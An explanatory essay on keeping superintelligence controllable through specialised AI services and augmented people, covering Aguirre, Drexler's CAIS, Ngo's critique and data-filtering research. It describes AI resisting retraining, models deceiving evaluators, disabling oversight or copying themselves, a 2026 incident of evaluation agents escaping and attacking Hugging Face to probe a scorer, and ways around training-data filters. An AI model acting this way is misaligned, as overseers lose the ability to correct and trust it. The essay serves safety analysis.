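# Controlling superintelligence by keeping machines specialised and augmenting people

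## The control problem and the proposal to avoid it

A superintelligence is a system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds the best people in almost every kind of thinking that matters. Nobody has built one, though several large technology companies have announced that they intend to. The control problem is how people could remain able to direct, correct and stop such a system. One response is alignment, the attempt to make the system's own aims match what people want. Another is to avoid building a single machine that needs so much control. Developers would instead spread superhuman ability across many specialised machines, each competent in one domain, and people would become more capable themselves so that they could keep making the decisions.

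### Why a superintelligent agent might escape control

The worry is mainly about agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions over many steps with little supervision. Developers make modern AI by adjusting the billions of numerical weights in a neural network until it scores well on its training tasks, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. They cannot tell from the weights which goal, if any, the network has acquired, and good behaviour in training is compatible with more than one. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) compares the difficulty to that of a high-functioning psychopath, who knows what other people consider right and can act accordingly without caring about it.

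Suppose a company asks a system to reduce pollution, but the system ends up pursuing a slightly different goal, low readings on pollution sensors. The two usually coincide. When they don't, people will want to retrain the system, which would make low readings less likely. The system's goal therefore gives it a reason to resist retraining.

A little algebra makes the step clearer. Let V be the value that the system's present goal assigns to a future in which the system carries on unchanged, and V′ the lower value it assigns to a future in which people retrain it. If resistance succeeds with probability s and costs c on the same scale, then resistance pays whenever

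s(V − V′) > c.

The error in the goal creates the gap between V and V′, and superior ability raises s and lowers c. A weak system with the same faulty goal would do better to cooperate, so its good conduct is poor evidence of how a stronger system would behave. Money, computing power and spare copies of itself help a system achieve nearly any goal, so the same reasoning applies to them. Aguirre compares such systems to corporations, whose pursuit of profit leads them to seek political influence and obscure inconvenient science, though nobody founded them for either purpose.

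The inequality assumes a system that plans and has a stable goal about the future state of the world. For a system concerned only with finishing its current answer, V and V′ are about equal and the argument barely applies. Whether training produces planners with such goals is an empirical question. Aguirre points to evaluations in which models deceived their evaluators, tried to disable oversight or copied themselves elsewhere, but he adds that they did so "in appropriate circumstances". Such tests are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it would do it unprompted. A less artificial case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, concluded in an August investigation that the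 attack seemed to be mainly an effort to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. This is roughly what happens in the pollution-sensor story, but with systems well short of superintelligence.

Overseers would also have trouble keeping up. Aguirre asks the reader to imagine a chief executive whose entire staff works at a hundred times her speed. Between one morning meeting and the next, they do a hundred days' work, making nearly five months of decisions. He supports the point more formally with the law of requisite variety, formulated by the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby in the 1950s, which says roughly that a controller needs as many dials as the thing it controls has degrees of freedom. Aguirre concludes from this and related results that the impossibility of controlling a superintelligence "approaches a mathematical fact", though he concedes that the results have not had the vetting usual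 in pure mathematics.

The law probably establishes less than that. A controller needs only enough variety to hold steady the outcomes it is meant to control, so a person with a dependable off switch can hold one very important outcome steady without following anything else the machine does. The difficulty is keeping the switch dependable, because under the inequality above a capable agent has a reason to interfere with it.

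People could lose control even if the machine never resists them. If a company's rivals use AI to make faster and better decisions, its managers will feel pressure to hand over more of their own, and Aguirre expects that they will eventually just click to approve what the AI decides. Perfect obedience would not prevent this, so solving alignment could still leave people with only nominal control.

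### Specialised machines and augmented people

The proposal challenges the argument's premises. Aguirre describes a narrow system as one whose scope and behaviour people can predict even when they cannot predict its results. A top chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it only plays chess. People can apply a single general-purpose model to a very wide range of tasks, and its scope and behaviour are uncertain as well as its results. A chess program has no representation of its programmers or the power supply, so it cannot plan against either.

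Even with specialised machines, somebody has to choose the goals, weigh one domain against another and notice when an answer in one field causes trouble in another. The proposal gives that work to people. Because the machines' output would be fast and hard to understand, it also calls for augmenting what people can think and do, through better software and organisation in the near term and perhaps brain implants and genetics later. Aguirre argues that nuclear physics does not need an artificial nuclear physicist, since there are already human ones who could use better tools. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services is the most developed account of the machine side of the proposal, in which general capability comes from many bounded systems.

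The two halves of the proposal depend on each other. If machines are specialised, people must be capable enough to combine their results, and augmented people would still be outmatched if someone else released a far more capable general agent.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre sorts AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is how far a system acts without outside input or oversight. Generality is breadth of scope and the ability to adapt to new tasks. Intelligence is competence at cognitive tasks, however few the system can do. He claims that the danger is most acute when all three are high, a combination that he said in March 2025 was still unique to humans.

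Autonomy, generality and intelligence each contribute to the argument that a system could escape control. A system without autonomy can affect the world only through a person who acts on its output. One without generality cannot work out how its overseers operate, and one without much intelligence loses any contest with them.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is far better than people at a single task and does not act by itself. Aguirre notes that it used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. A driverless car completes a whole journey by itself, but only on roads. The chatbots of 2023 were general but passive. They could draft a contract or explain a theorem, and the user decided what to do with the text. The agents of 2026 take an instruction, plan, run programs, check the results and try again. They come closest to the grade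 that Aguirre calls "expert-competitive", with expert performance on most tasks and significant but limited autonomy.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | Superhuman at one task |
| Driverless car | High, on the road | Low | Roughly a competent driver's |
| Chatbot of 2023 | Low | High | Roughly a typical person's, over many tasks |
| Agent of 2026 | Fairly high | High | Expert in many tasks, uneven in others |

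These placements are rough, and Aguirre says in a note that pushing hard on any one of the properties tends to raise the others. His example of reliability suggests why. If each step of a job succeeds 97 per cent of the time, and any mistake is fatal, a job of about 23 steps succeeds half the time. At 99.5 per cent, the half-way point moves to about 138 steps. A modest gain in competence therefore lets the system work unsupervised for six times as long. The chatbots of 2023 were passive largely because nobody could trust them with a long chain of actions, and the safety that came from this passivity disappears as the models improve.

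A system outside the danger zone can still be harmful. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive, because of what a malicious user could do with it. His three properties are a much weaker guide to misuse than to loss of control.

### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of a large number of lesser minds that together vastly outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, in the way that a human thinks better than a chimpanzee.

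In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) had already distinguished in a similar way between "weak" superhumanity, a human-equivalent mind run fast, and "strong" superhumanity, which speed alone would not produce. He suggested that a dog's mind running for a thousand years might never reach a human insight. Yet he thought even weak superhumanity would be impossible to confine. If a machine thought a million times faster than its keepers, it could do three years of planning in about a minute and a half of their time, and it would eventually give them helpful advice that also let it escape.

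Proposals to distribute ability aim at the collective form for practical reasons. It is the only form with working precedents, since large firms and the scientific community already do things that no member could do alone. Its performance grows with the number of parts and the quality of their organisation, so no part has to be beyond human understanding. Unlike a single very fast or very deep mind, a collective also has to pass work between its parts, and a person can inspect or halt the work at each handover.

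Collectives do well on problems that divide into pieces, such as sequencing a genome or checking a large program. The drawback of choosing a collective is that it does less well where progress depends on one mind holding the whole problem at once. Bostrom also allowed that a collective could become so tightly integrated that it amounts to a single intellect, which would remove the handovers where people might have stepped in.

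### From man-computer symbiosis to the singularity

The idea of augmenting people is older than most of AI. Ashby suggested in 1956 that people could amplify intellectual power much as they amplify physical power. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) described a division of labour that would still serve as a statement of the idea. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, fix the criteria and evaluate the results, while computers did the routine work that prepares the way for decisions. Licklider expected this partnership to be productive but temporary, because he thought machines would eventually surpass people at thinking and do without their direction.

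In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), Douglas Engelbart of the Stanford Research Institute aimed to give people direct help in understanding complex situations. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963) lists three gains: quicker comprehension, better comprehension, and a useful grasp of situations that were previously too complex to grasp at all. The last of these is the gain that matters for control, because an overseer who merely works faster may still not understand what she is approving. Engelbart also saw a feedback loop in which better tools for handling information help people design better tools.

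In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) described a cycle of improvement that no longer depended on people. A machine that surpassed everyone at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good welcomed the prospect, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The control problem is largely the question of whether anyone can meet that condition.

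Vinge brought the two lines together. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers alone, computer networks combined with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it much easier than pure AI, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. The projects he suggested included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, and decision-support systems in which the user and the program guide each other.

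Vinge had hoped to find that augmenting people was clearly safer, but reported that he had not. Augmenting individuals could create what he called "a rather sinister elite", and humans have an evolved habit of deadly competition that a machine built from scratch might lack. His objection concerns who is augmented and what they do with their new abilities. It leaves open whether augmented people could supervise specialised machines, which is a narrower task than becoming superhuman.

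### What the proposal needs

People remain in control under this arrangement only if six conditions all hold. If any one of them fails, a general and autonomous superintelligence, or something that works like one, becomes possible again.

1. Developers can bound a system's abilities. GPT-4's training task was to produce text accurately, and the model acquired skills that its trainers had neither intended nor predicted. Confining a model to one domain takes a method, and also a test that the method has worked.

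2. Bounded systems are good enough. Driving looks like a narrow task, yet Aguirre observes that a car needs wide knowledge of the world to reach the reliability that safety demands. If medicine and engineering are like driving, a specialist will either fall short or stop being a specialist.

3. Advice does not become action. A system that only makes recommendations keeps a person in the loop until the person starts to approve everything, or connects the output to a program that carries it out.

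4. The parts do not combine into an uncontrolled whole. Aguirre accepts that a composite of modest components could be both highly general and highly capable, provided it stays strictly controllable. Somebody has to establish that for the composite, since limits on each component do not guarantee it.

5. People can judge in time. They need to understand enough of what the machines produce to reject the bad parts, and to do it before the decision has lost its point.

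6. Rivals do not defect. Vinge thought that safety rules strict enough to work would leave a machine plainly inferior to unrestricted ones, and that a ban would merely ensure that someone else got there first. Aguirre thinks governments could hold the line by limiting computing power, because so few companies make the necessary chips.

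## Comprehensive AI Services: general capability from many bounded systems

The first four of the six conditions concern the machines. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his earlier work on nanotechnology, describes machines that might meet all four. He calls his model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. An AI service, in his sense, delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Examples include a translation program and a program that designs an engine part. Drexler offered the model both as a description of where AI development was already heading and as advice on how to continue, and the advice has held up better.

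### Intelligence as the ability to perform tasks

People use "intelligent" to describe both a child who learns quickly and an expert who can already do difficult work. Drexler thinks that failing to distinguish these two meanings has confused the discussion of superintelligence. If a drug stopped an expert from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems, and people would still call her intelligent. AI developers routinely separate learning from use by training a system and then releasing it as a fixed piece of software. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good ones. This reward adjusts the program during training but has no role once the program is in use.

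Fixed software is easier to control, because the version that customers use is the version that developers tested. But in his summary of the report *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2019) pointed out that a trained system with access to an external memory can keep learning and planning while in use, even though nobody retrains it. The agents of 2026 do both during a job, so freezing their weights gives less assurance than it would for a translation program.

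Drexler then considers what people want from AI, such as having a car driven, a spacecraft designed or a patient cared for. None of these jobs takes every competence. When people have a new need, they only need a way to get a new service, and AI can learn to develop services. The model is general because, for any task, either a suitable service already exists or a service-developing service can produce one, by training a new system or connecting old ones. Shah explains that "comprehensive" plays the same role here as "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for one system that can do nearly any cognitive task. Together, the services can do anything, even if each does only one job.

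### Recursive improvement without a self-improving agent

In Good's intelligence explosion, a single machine designs a better successor. Drexler accepts that an explosion could happen but argues that it does not require such a machine. His premise is that advances in AI will let developers automate and speed up human tasks of every kind, a few at a time. AI research consists of such tasks, so advances in AI will speed it up too, without any single system having to do all of it.

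Devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips are only loosely connected, and different tools can do each job. Drexler pointed to work from 2017 in which programs searched automatically for better network designs and training rules, within a range of options that human researchers had laid out. When such a tool finds an improvement, the improvement joins the common stock of methods, and developers use it to build the next generation of tools. Suppose A measures the quality of that common stock, and research goes faster the better it is:

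dA/dt = kAᵖ, where k is a positive constant.

If p is 1, quality grows exponentially, and if p exceeds 1, it grows faster than that. The equation is the same whether A describes one machine's internals or a whole industry's tools, so spreading improvement across many systems does not in itself slow it. Drexler expects a pace with "no obvious limits", and he warns that familiar harms such as criminal use and economic disruption may arrive sooner than people expect.

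Drexler argues that AI research can produce agents but does not depend on them. He reasons that before a self-improving system could become good enough at everything to seize control, it would have to be good at AI development. Its developers could use that skill in their ordinary research, where they can inspect and test each piece, and they would gain little by confining it to an agent. They could still build agents where a job calls for them, but those agents would be stable and each would have a limited task.

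Services that can build anything can still build a dangerous agent, and he thinks someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. He hopes that by then people will have used their superintelligent services to strengthen the world's defences.

In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, asked where the time to prepare would come from, since somebody would assemble an agent from the available services as soon as possible if it offered a chance to take over the world. Shah suggested that a long-term planner might need a conceptual advance, because existing methods produced systems that optimise over limited periods. Dai asked why that advance should come later than the ones that services need. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that it would, but said he did not really know why. He agreed that this was an important crux and that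 Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone.

### Participation, guidance and monitoring

Drexler argues that if AI can do research at great speed, whether a company falls behind by keeping people involved depends on what those people do. Participation means acting inside the research loop, so the next step may have to wait for a person. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, for example by trying new components in applications and steering resources towards the useful ones. Monitoring means watching the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, so that people can step in if something looks dangerous. Guidance and monitoring can go on alongside the loop, so in his view only participation need slow it.

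The incentive to remove people from research is strong, and it grows as the machines improve. Suppose a round of experiments takes 20 hours of machine work and 4 hours of a researcher's time, or 24 hours in total. If the machines become 100 times faster, the round takes 4.2 hours, which is less than six times as fast as before. Without the researcher, it takes 0.2 hours, which is 120 times as fast as the original round.

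Monitoring doesn't delay research if the work continues while people inspect it, but the drawback is that more can change between inspections. With the same numbers, an inspector who looks at the work once a day used to see every round and now sees one in 120. Drexler leaves what monitors should look for, and when they should intervene, to the experience and safety research of the time.

Drexler is willing to let basic research run fast because the algorithms, training methods and components it produces need not affect the outside world directly. His argument about speed does not cover applications, such as a medical service, which do affect the world and which he says bring different risks. He expects many applications to involve people extensively during development, since somebody has to say what the service is for and whether it works.

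### A design service, step by step

Design engineering is a good test of Drexler's proposal because it is a hard case. An effective design service has to talk with people, understand the outside world and make plans. Bostrom had warned that a system with these abilities could be dangerous even if it only answered questions, since it might recruit people as unwitting tools. Drexler responds by looking at how engineers already divide the work.

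Suppose a town wants a footbridge. A conversational component turns the residents' words, sketches and references to other bridges into an informal description of a crossing for walkers and wheelchairs that does not spoil the view. A second component translates this description into formal requirements such as span, load, gradient and cost. It also translates the requirements back into an informal description, so that the residents can see what they have asked for and correct it.

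The core of the service then proposes a candidate bridge, simulates it, scores it against the requirements and tries again. The requirements include general constraints that nobody thought to state, such as not blocking the river. The service can store useful designs in a shared library for later projects.

The town finally receives several proposals with different costs, benefits and risks, along with competing designs from elsewhere, and its people choose among them. Drexler prefers a set of options to a single best answer because human preferences do not always reduce to one consistent score. If the town builds the bridge, experience with it helps developers improve the service.

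Each component needs only the knowledge that its own job requires:

| Component | Knowledge it needs | What developers select it for |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Language, sketches, what people commonly want | Faithful descriptions of a request |
| Specification | How informal wishes translate into engineering terms | Requirements that fit the description |
| Generate-and-test | Physics, materials, earlier designs | Designs that score well on the requirements |
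| Model of human approval | What people tend to object to | Accurate predictions of objections |
| Development of the service | AI methods, results from past projects | Components that do well at design work |

In practice Drexler expects a finer division, because designing a chip takes different methods from designing an aircraft. No component is tasked with improving its own structure or maximising a utility function (a numerical ranking of possible futures). The component that searches for designs needs no information about who sits on the town council, because a separate component handles communication with the council. Developers also select each component for efficiency, so computing time used outside its task counts against it. Drexler writes that optimised components will have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". In terms of the earlier inequality, a component whose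 task ends when it delivers its output gains almost nothing from resisting retraining.

Drexler argues that a system made of rational agents need not behave like one rational agent. A voting cycle shows how this can happen. Suppose three evaluators rank designs X, Y and Z. One prefers X to Y to Z, another Y to Z to X, and the third Z to X to Y. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No utility function could produce those choices, although each evaluator is consistent. But the example shows only that a group can lack a single goal, not that every group does. Many companies pursue profit steadily even though the people in them want different things.

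In the discussion of Shah's summary, Dai raised a problem with planning. A bounded service asked for a plan to cure cancer would finish its job and stop, but the plan could still include causing human extinction and deceiving anyone who might interfere. A person who reviewed the plan would reject it, but somebody in a hurry to build an agent might skip that review and send the plan straight to machines that carry it out. Shah replied that the danger would have moved from the service into the plan, where people could more easily find and fix it, though he said he couldn't really explain why it would be easier.

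Dai's question also applies to the footbridge. The generate-and-test component scores the predicted effects of a finished bridge, so it does optimise over possible futures, though only a small range of them. The specification keeps that range small. Drexler describes engineering goals as bounded in space, time and value, which is plausible for a bridge. A request to cure cancer or to make a country secure has much vaguer bounds, so keeping the range small would depend much more on the people who review the result.

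Drexler treats human review as part of what makes a design service valuable, since design is largely a matter of finding out what people want. He does not think review is sufficient, because people sometimes want things that harm them, and developers competing for customers may end up with services that favour seductive designs over good ones.

### Ngo's dilemma

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) objected that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo, an AI researcher who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, agreed that services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he had doubts about what would happen after that.

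Ngo used the essay he was writing as an example of why weak services would be hard to combine. While writing, he had to keep in mind, most of the time, an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations, reading and general knowledge and changed as he wrote. He could not see how to divide that understanding between services, or how one service could pass it to another that wrote essays. He did not object to modules as such, but he argued that people are not clever enough to design the best internal divisions of a mind, so a system that has to use divisions people can understand will lose to one that learns its own. He added that if a module does not have to perform a known task, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and calling a system a set of services would no longer be any assurance of safety.

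Ngo also noted that people reuse most of the same mental faculties across tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it would be more efficient to combine the services into one system, and more efficient still if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. The result would be the kind of system that CAIS was supposed to avoid.

Keeping the services separate creates a different problem, because an overseer has to combine them for each new task. Ngo expected this overseer to need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning and enough time to carry out complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them. He guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case the disagreement is about how competitive such an overseer would be.

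The answer probably varies by task. Bridge design divides easily because engineers have developed, over generations, drawings, load tables and specifications that one person can hand to another. Half-formed ideas have no equivalent, so research groups share them slowly, through drafts and long conversations. A machine that could hold all of the material at once would not need to share them. Ngo's dilemma is therefore strongest for open-ended research and strategy, which matter a great deal for control.

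Ngo expected commercial pressure to have the same effect. He thought, as Aguirre does, that companies would hand over more and more decisions to AI, and that their narrow systems would then merge into one, perhaps with an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. Drexler's report, however, argues that competition gives leaders little reason to hand over strategic decisions.

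### One integrated agent, or many services

Shah reached a similar conclusion from the recent history of machine learning. Engineers used to build systems for vision or language in separate stages, with a person deciding what each stage should pass on. In end-to-end training, a single network learns all the steps from input to output. Shah observed that end-to-end training had overtaken the structured approach in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be doing so in robotics. He expected services to arrive first, because structured approaches tend to be available sooner and need less computing power. But once someone could build an integrated agent, he thought it would outperform the services at most tasks.

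Drexler answers that end-to-end training is compatible with his model. Developers can train a translation service end to end and it will still only translate. He thinks the best way to get broad abilities is to combine several well-focused ones. This is a good reply about any single service, but it does not settle whether one network that learns translation, law and programming together would do better at all of them than three networks that learn them separately. Large language models soon provided evidence on this.

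### The criticism from general-purpose models

Drexler's report appeared shortly before GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an online essay from 2023, argues that the report therefore missed the most important development in the field. The essay interprets the report as describing a separate model for each task in the economy, each trained from scratch. Companies found it far cheaper to train one general-purpose model and then adapt it to particular tasks with a little further training, known as fine-tuning.

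A simple cost model explains why. Let S be the cost of training a specialist from scratch, F the cost of training a general-purpose model, and a the cost of adapting it to one task. For n tasks, the general route is cheaper when

F + na < nS, or n > F/(S − a).

If a general model costs fifty times as much to train as a specialist, and adapting it to each task costs a hundredth as much as training a specialist, the general route is cheaper overall once there are at least 51 tasks. Training separate specialists would have spread automation out over time, starting with the cheapest and most profitable tasks, whereas a general model can make many tasks practical to automate at about the same time.

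Only a few companies can afford F, so development becomes highly concentrated. The adapted models also derive from the same model and may share its flaws, which makes them less useful as checks on one another than separately developed systems would be.

The essay concludes that CAIS needs updating but that its main ideas may survive. A commenter on the essay thought this too generous. The commenter said that Drexler had described modular services that people could connect like products in an economy, but the field had produced three large laboratories with three large models. The commenter added that every copy of GPT-4 had the same memories and much the same values, which made GPT-4 closer to a single entity than a reader of the 2019 report would have expected.

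The essay's author conceded that GPT-4 was general and not very modular, but replied that it still behaved as a bounded service. Its copies did not coordinate to pursue long-term goals. Another commenter recalled Drexler saying that he could easily imagine the whole CAIS ecosystem on one floor of the DeepMind building, so concentration alone does not refute him.

Both sides had a point in 2023, since GPT-4 was general but had little autonomy. The reply is harder to make about the agents of 2026, which can work unattended for hours.

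### What Drexler holds now

Since June 2024, Drexler has restated his views in *AI Prospects*, a series of online essays. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he admits that when he wrote the report he "had no idea of the potential strength and generality of LLMs", or large language models. He maintains that the report's broader picture still holds, because generality has itself become a specialised role. Large models keep track of the context, reason at a high level and delegate tasks, while smaller models and conventional programs provide expertise in particular fields. His example is Biomni, a biomedical system from a Stanford research group, in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases.

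He also makes an economic case for specialists. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (its adjustable weights) times the amount of training text. The best amount of text is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the computation needed grows with the square of the model's size. The computation used to train one model of 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 models of 5 billion. Together the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters, respectively, in which to store knowledge.

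Drexler notes that this calculation covers only the cost of computing. By the same rule, a model a tenth of the size should train on a tenth as much text, so 100 of them need ten times as much text in total. If there isn't that much text specific to their fields, the models will use much of their capacity to learn the same things as each other. Specialised models also need experts to choose the training data and judge the results, and most of those experts work in hospitals, universities and engineering firms. Drexler expects AI assistants to help these experts build models even if they have no specialist training in machine learning.

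In this newer version, a general model has the role of Ngo's overseer. Drexler recognises the risk, and writes that a model specialised in coordination could direct enormous resources with minimal capabilities of its own. He proposes filtering the coordinator's training data to limit what it knows, and monitoring which specialists it calls on and for what. He also thinks that limits on computing power will become less effective as training costs fall. If he is right, Aguirre's plan for holding rivals to the arrangement will be harder to carry out.

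By January 2026 Drexler had drawn the series together in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. Its central claim is that intelligence is a resource people can organise. His model is large human institutions, which have sent people to the Moon although no single person understood the whole project. Competing AI systems would propose plans and criticise each other's, and people would choose among them with AI advice. Specialised systems would carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets and limited authority, while others monitored the results. A system that completes an assignment on time and within budget has no reason to accumulate resources. Drexler accepts the usual argument about systems that persistently pursue an unbounded goal, but denies that high capability has to come with such a goal.

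Even in 2019, Drexler thought a service could draw on very broad knowledge for a narrow task such as translation, but he expected services to come from many specialised systems. In his later essays, a general-purpose model can fill almost any role and is limited mainly by its assignment, budget and permissions. This fits current technology much better, but it gives up some protection. The chess program in Aguirre's example cannot plan against its programmers because it has no information about them, whereas a general model asked to play chess may have a great deal of information about programmers, and only its training and deployment prevent it from using that information.

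### AI research in 2026

Drexler's model depends more on AI research than on any other task, and companies are now automating it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would each take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that "people still set our research priorities". It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

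Anthropic used a different measure in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That is far below the share of merged code that Claude wrote, which Anthropic put at over 80 per cent for May in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

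Both companies are reporting on themselves, and both have an interest in appearing to be ahead. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI measured a type of task while Anthropic measured a share of all work, so the two announcements do not show which company has automated more.

An independent test showed more modest capability. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that the agents found it harder to judge what counts as a good answer than to build and run the experiments.

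Several of these findings fit Drexler's model. Improvement is coming from a research process that involves many people and programs, and it has not required a machine that rewrites itself. People at OpenAI still provide guidance in his sense, since they choose the priorities, and they still participate in the work. Help Net Security, a trade news site, reported in September 2026 that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks of four to eight hours had needed human intervention. As long as that is so, the research process cannot run much faster than the people in it, and the pressure to remove them will grow as the agents become more reliable.

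Drexler wrongly expected the research process to be divided among specialised tools. Companies instead use general agents that read the code, plan an experiment, write the program, run it and interpret the results. He could fairly answer that each assignment is still bounded, since OpenAI describes well-defined tasks that would take a person a few days. But an agent that can do all those research steps has most of the abilities that he would have kept in separate tools.

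The July attack on Hugging Face also weakens Drexler's argument that basic research can safely run fast because its products need not affect the world directly. The agents responsible had not been deployed to customers. They were taking part in an evaluation, and Drexler counts testing as part of development. His argument may hold for an algorithm or a training method, but it does not hold for an agent that can escape its test environment. People who monitor such research therefore have to watch the experiments while they run, as well as the components they produce.

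## Keeping a model's abilities narrow

Drexler's later essays rely on assignments, budgets and permissions to constrain a general-purpose model. A more cautious developer would want the model to lack the unwanted abilities. Researchers have tried several ways to build models without them, mostly at small scale. How well these methods work depends a good deal on what "specialised" means.

### Three meanings of "specialised"

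A system with narrow knowledge has information about only one field. A system with narrow skill can do only one kind of work, even if someone tries to make it do something else. A system with a narrow permitted task may be able to do many things, but its instructions and its connections to the outside world allow only one of them.

Drexler uses machine translation to show that a system with a narrow task can have very broad knowledge. Translating a match report well requires knowledge of sport, and translating a novel requires knowledge of human motives, so developers have a reason to keep adding knowledge of every kind. Google trained one of its systems on tens of millions of sentence pairs, and a later model of much the same design handled 12 language pairs. Researchers found that this later model's internal encodings were similar for sentences with the same meaning, even in different languages.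 The model still only translated text. Nobody had written a formal definition of translation, because the training examples and scoring had defined the task well enough.

Drexler writes the translator's type as string → string, meaning that it takes in text and returns text. A chatbot has the same type, so the type alone doesn't confine the translator. Its training does, because it gave the translator no practice in using its knowledge of chemistry for anything but translating chemistry. A general-purpose model told to translate also takes in and returns text, but its skills aren't narrow.

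| System | Knowledge | Skills | Permitted task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Narrow | Narrow | Narrow |
| Model trained only to translate | Broad | Narrow | Narrow |
| General-purpose model trained without medical texts | Broad, with a gap | Broad, with a gap | Broad |
| General-purpose model told to translate | Broad | Broad | Narrow |

Drexler leaves open how many tasks are like translation.

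### Training on one domain from scratch

The most direct way to make a specialised model is to train a new network only on data from one field. Language-model developers seldom do this. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that most of today's domain-specific models are fine-tuned general models. They asked whether a network can always learn a narrow skill from narrow data.

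They tested this with an artificial task. The input is a row of ones and zeros. The first four bits are switches, each of which turns on a subtask, and the other 64 hold the data. A simple subtask asks whether four particular data bits contain an odd or even number of ones, and the network has to discover which four bits matter. With all four switches on, the network has to give the answer for all 16 relevant bits together. If p₁ to p₄ are the answers to the simple subtasks, with 1 for odd and 0 for even, the answer to the composite task is

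p₁ ⊕ p₂ ⊕ p₃ ⊕ p₄,

where ⊕ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1.

Michaud and his co-authors trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When the training data also included the four simple subtasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task, usually within 200 million examples, even though only a fifth of those examples were composite. This may be because there are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. A network that already knows the simple subtasks only has to combine four answers.

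A specialist model may therefore need training outside its field, which would give it skills its developers did not want. The researchers call their task contrived and do not know how often such strong effects occur in real work. They note that self-driving cars do not need to learn from a broad body of text. Training from scratch probably suits fields that have plenty of their own data and require little knowledge from other fields.

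### Filtering the training data

Developers can also train a general-purpose model but leave out texts on subjects they don't want it to know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology related to weapons. As a stand-in for that knowledge, they tested for harmless but related knowledge with a public set of exam questions. Their first filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 per cent of the main training set. The stricter version deleted every flagged document. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents from the final stage of training and restored those it classed as harmless.

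They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The original test was an unreliable measure of what the models knew, because always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing at random. After the team removed questions that could be answered using such clues and had the models assess each answer separately, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general ability.

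To test whether the effect of filtering would last, the team retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the missing material. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred. Even so, each attack took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would find the data harder to get than the computing power, since the test questions and accompanying texts had cost over $200,000 to produce. That cost might stop an individual but would not stop a government or a large company.

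Giving the models the missing information was a much easier way around the filter. The team wrote 1,000 questions about biology papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models did well on these, because the filter had narrowed their knowledge without removing their ability to read a paper and use what it said. A search tool could therefore give an agent much of what the filter had taken out.

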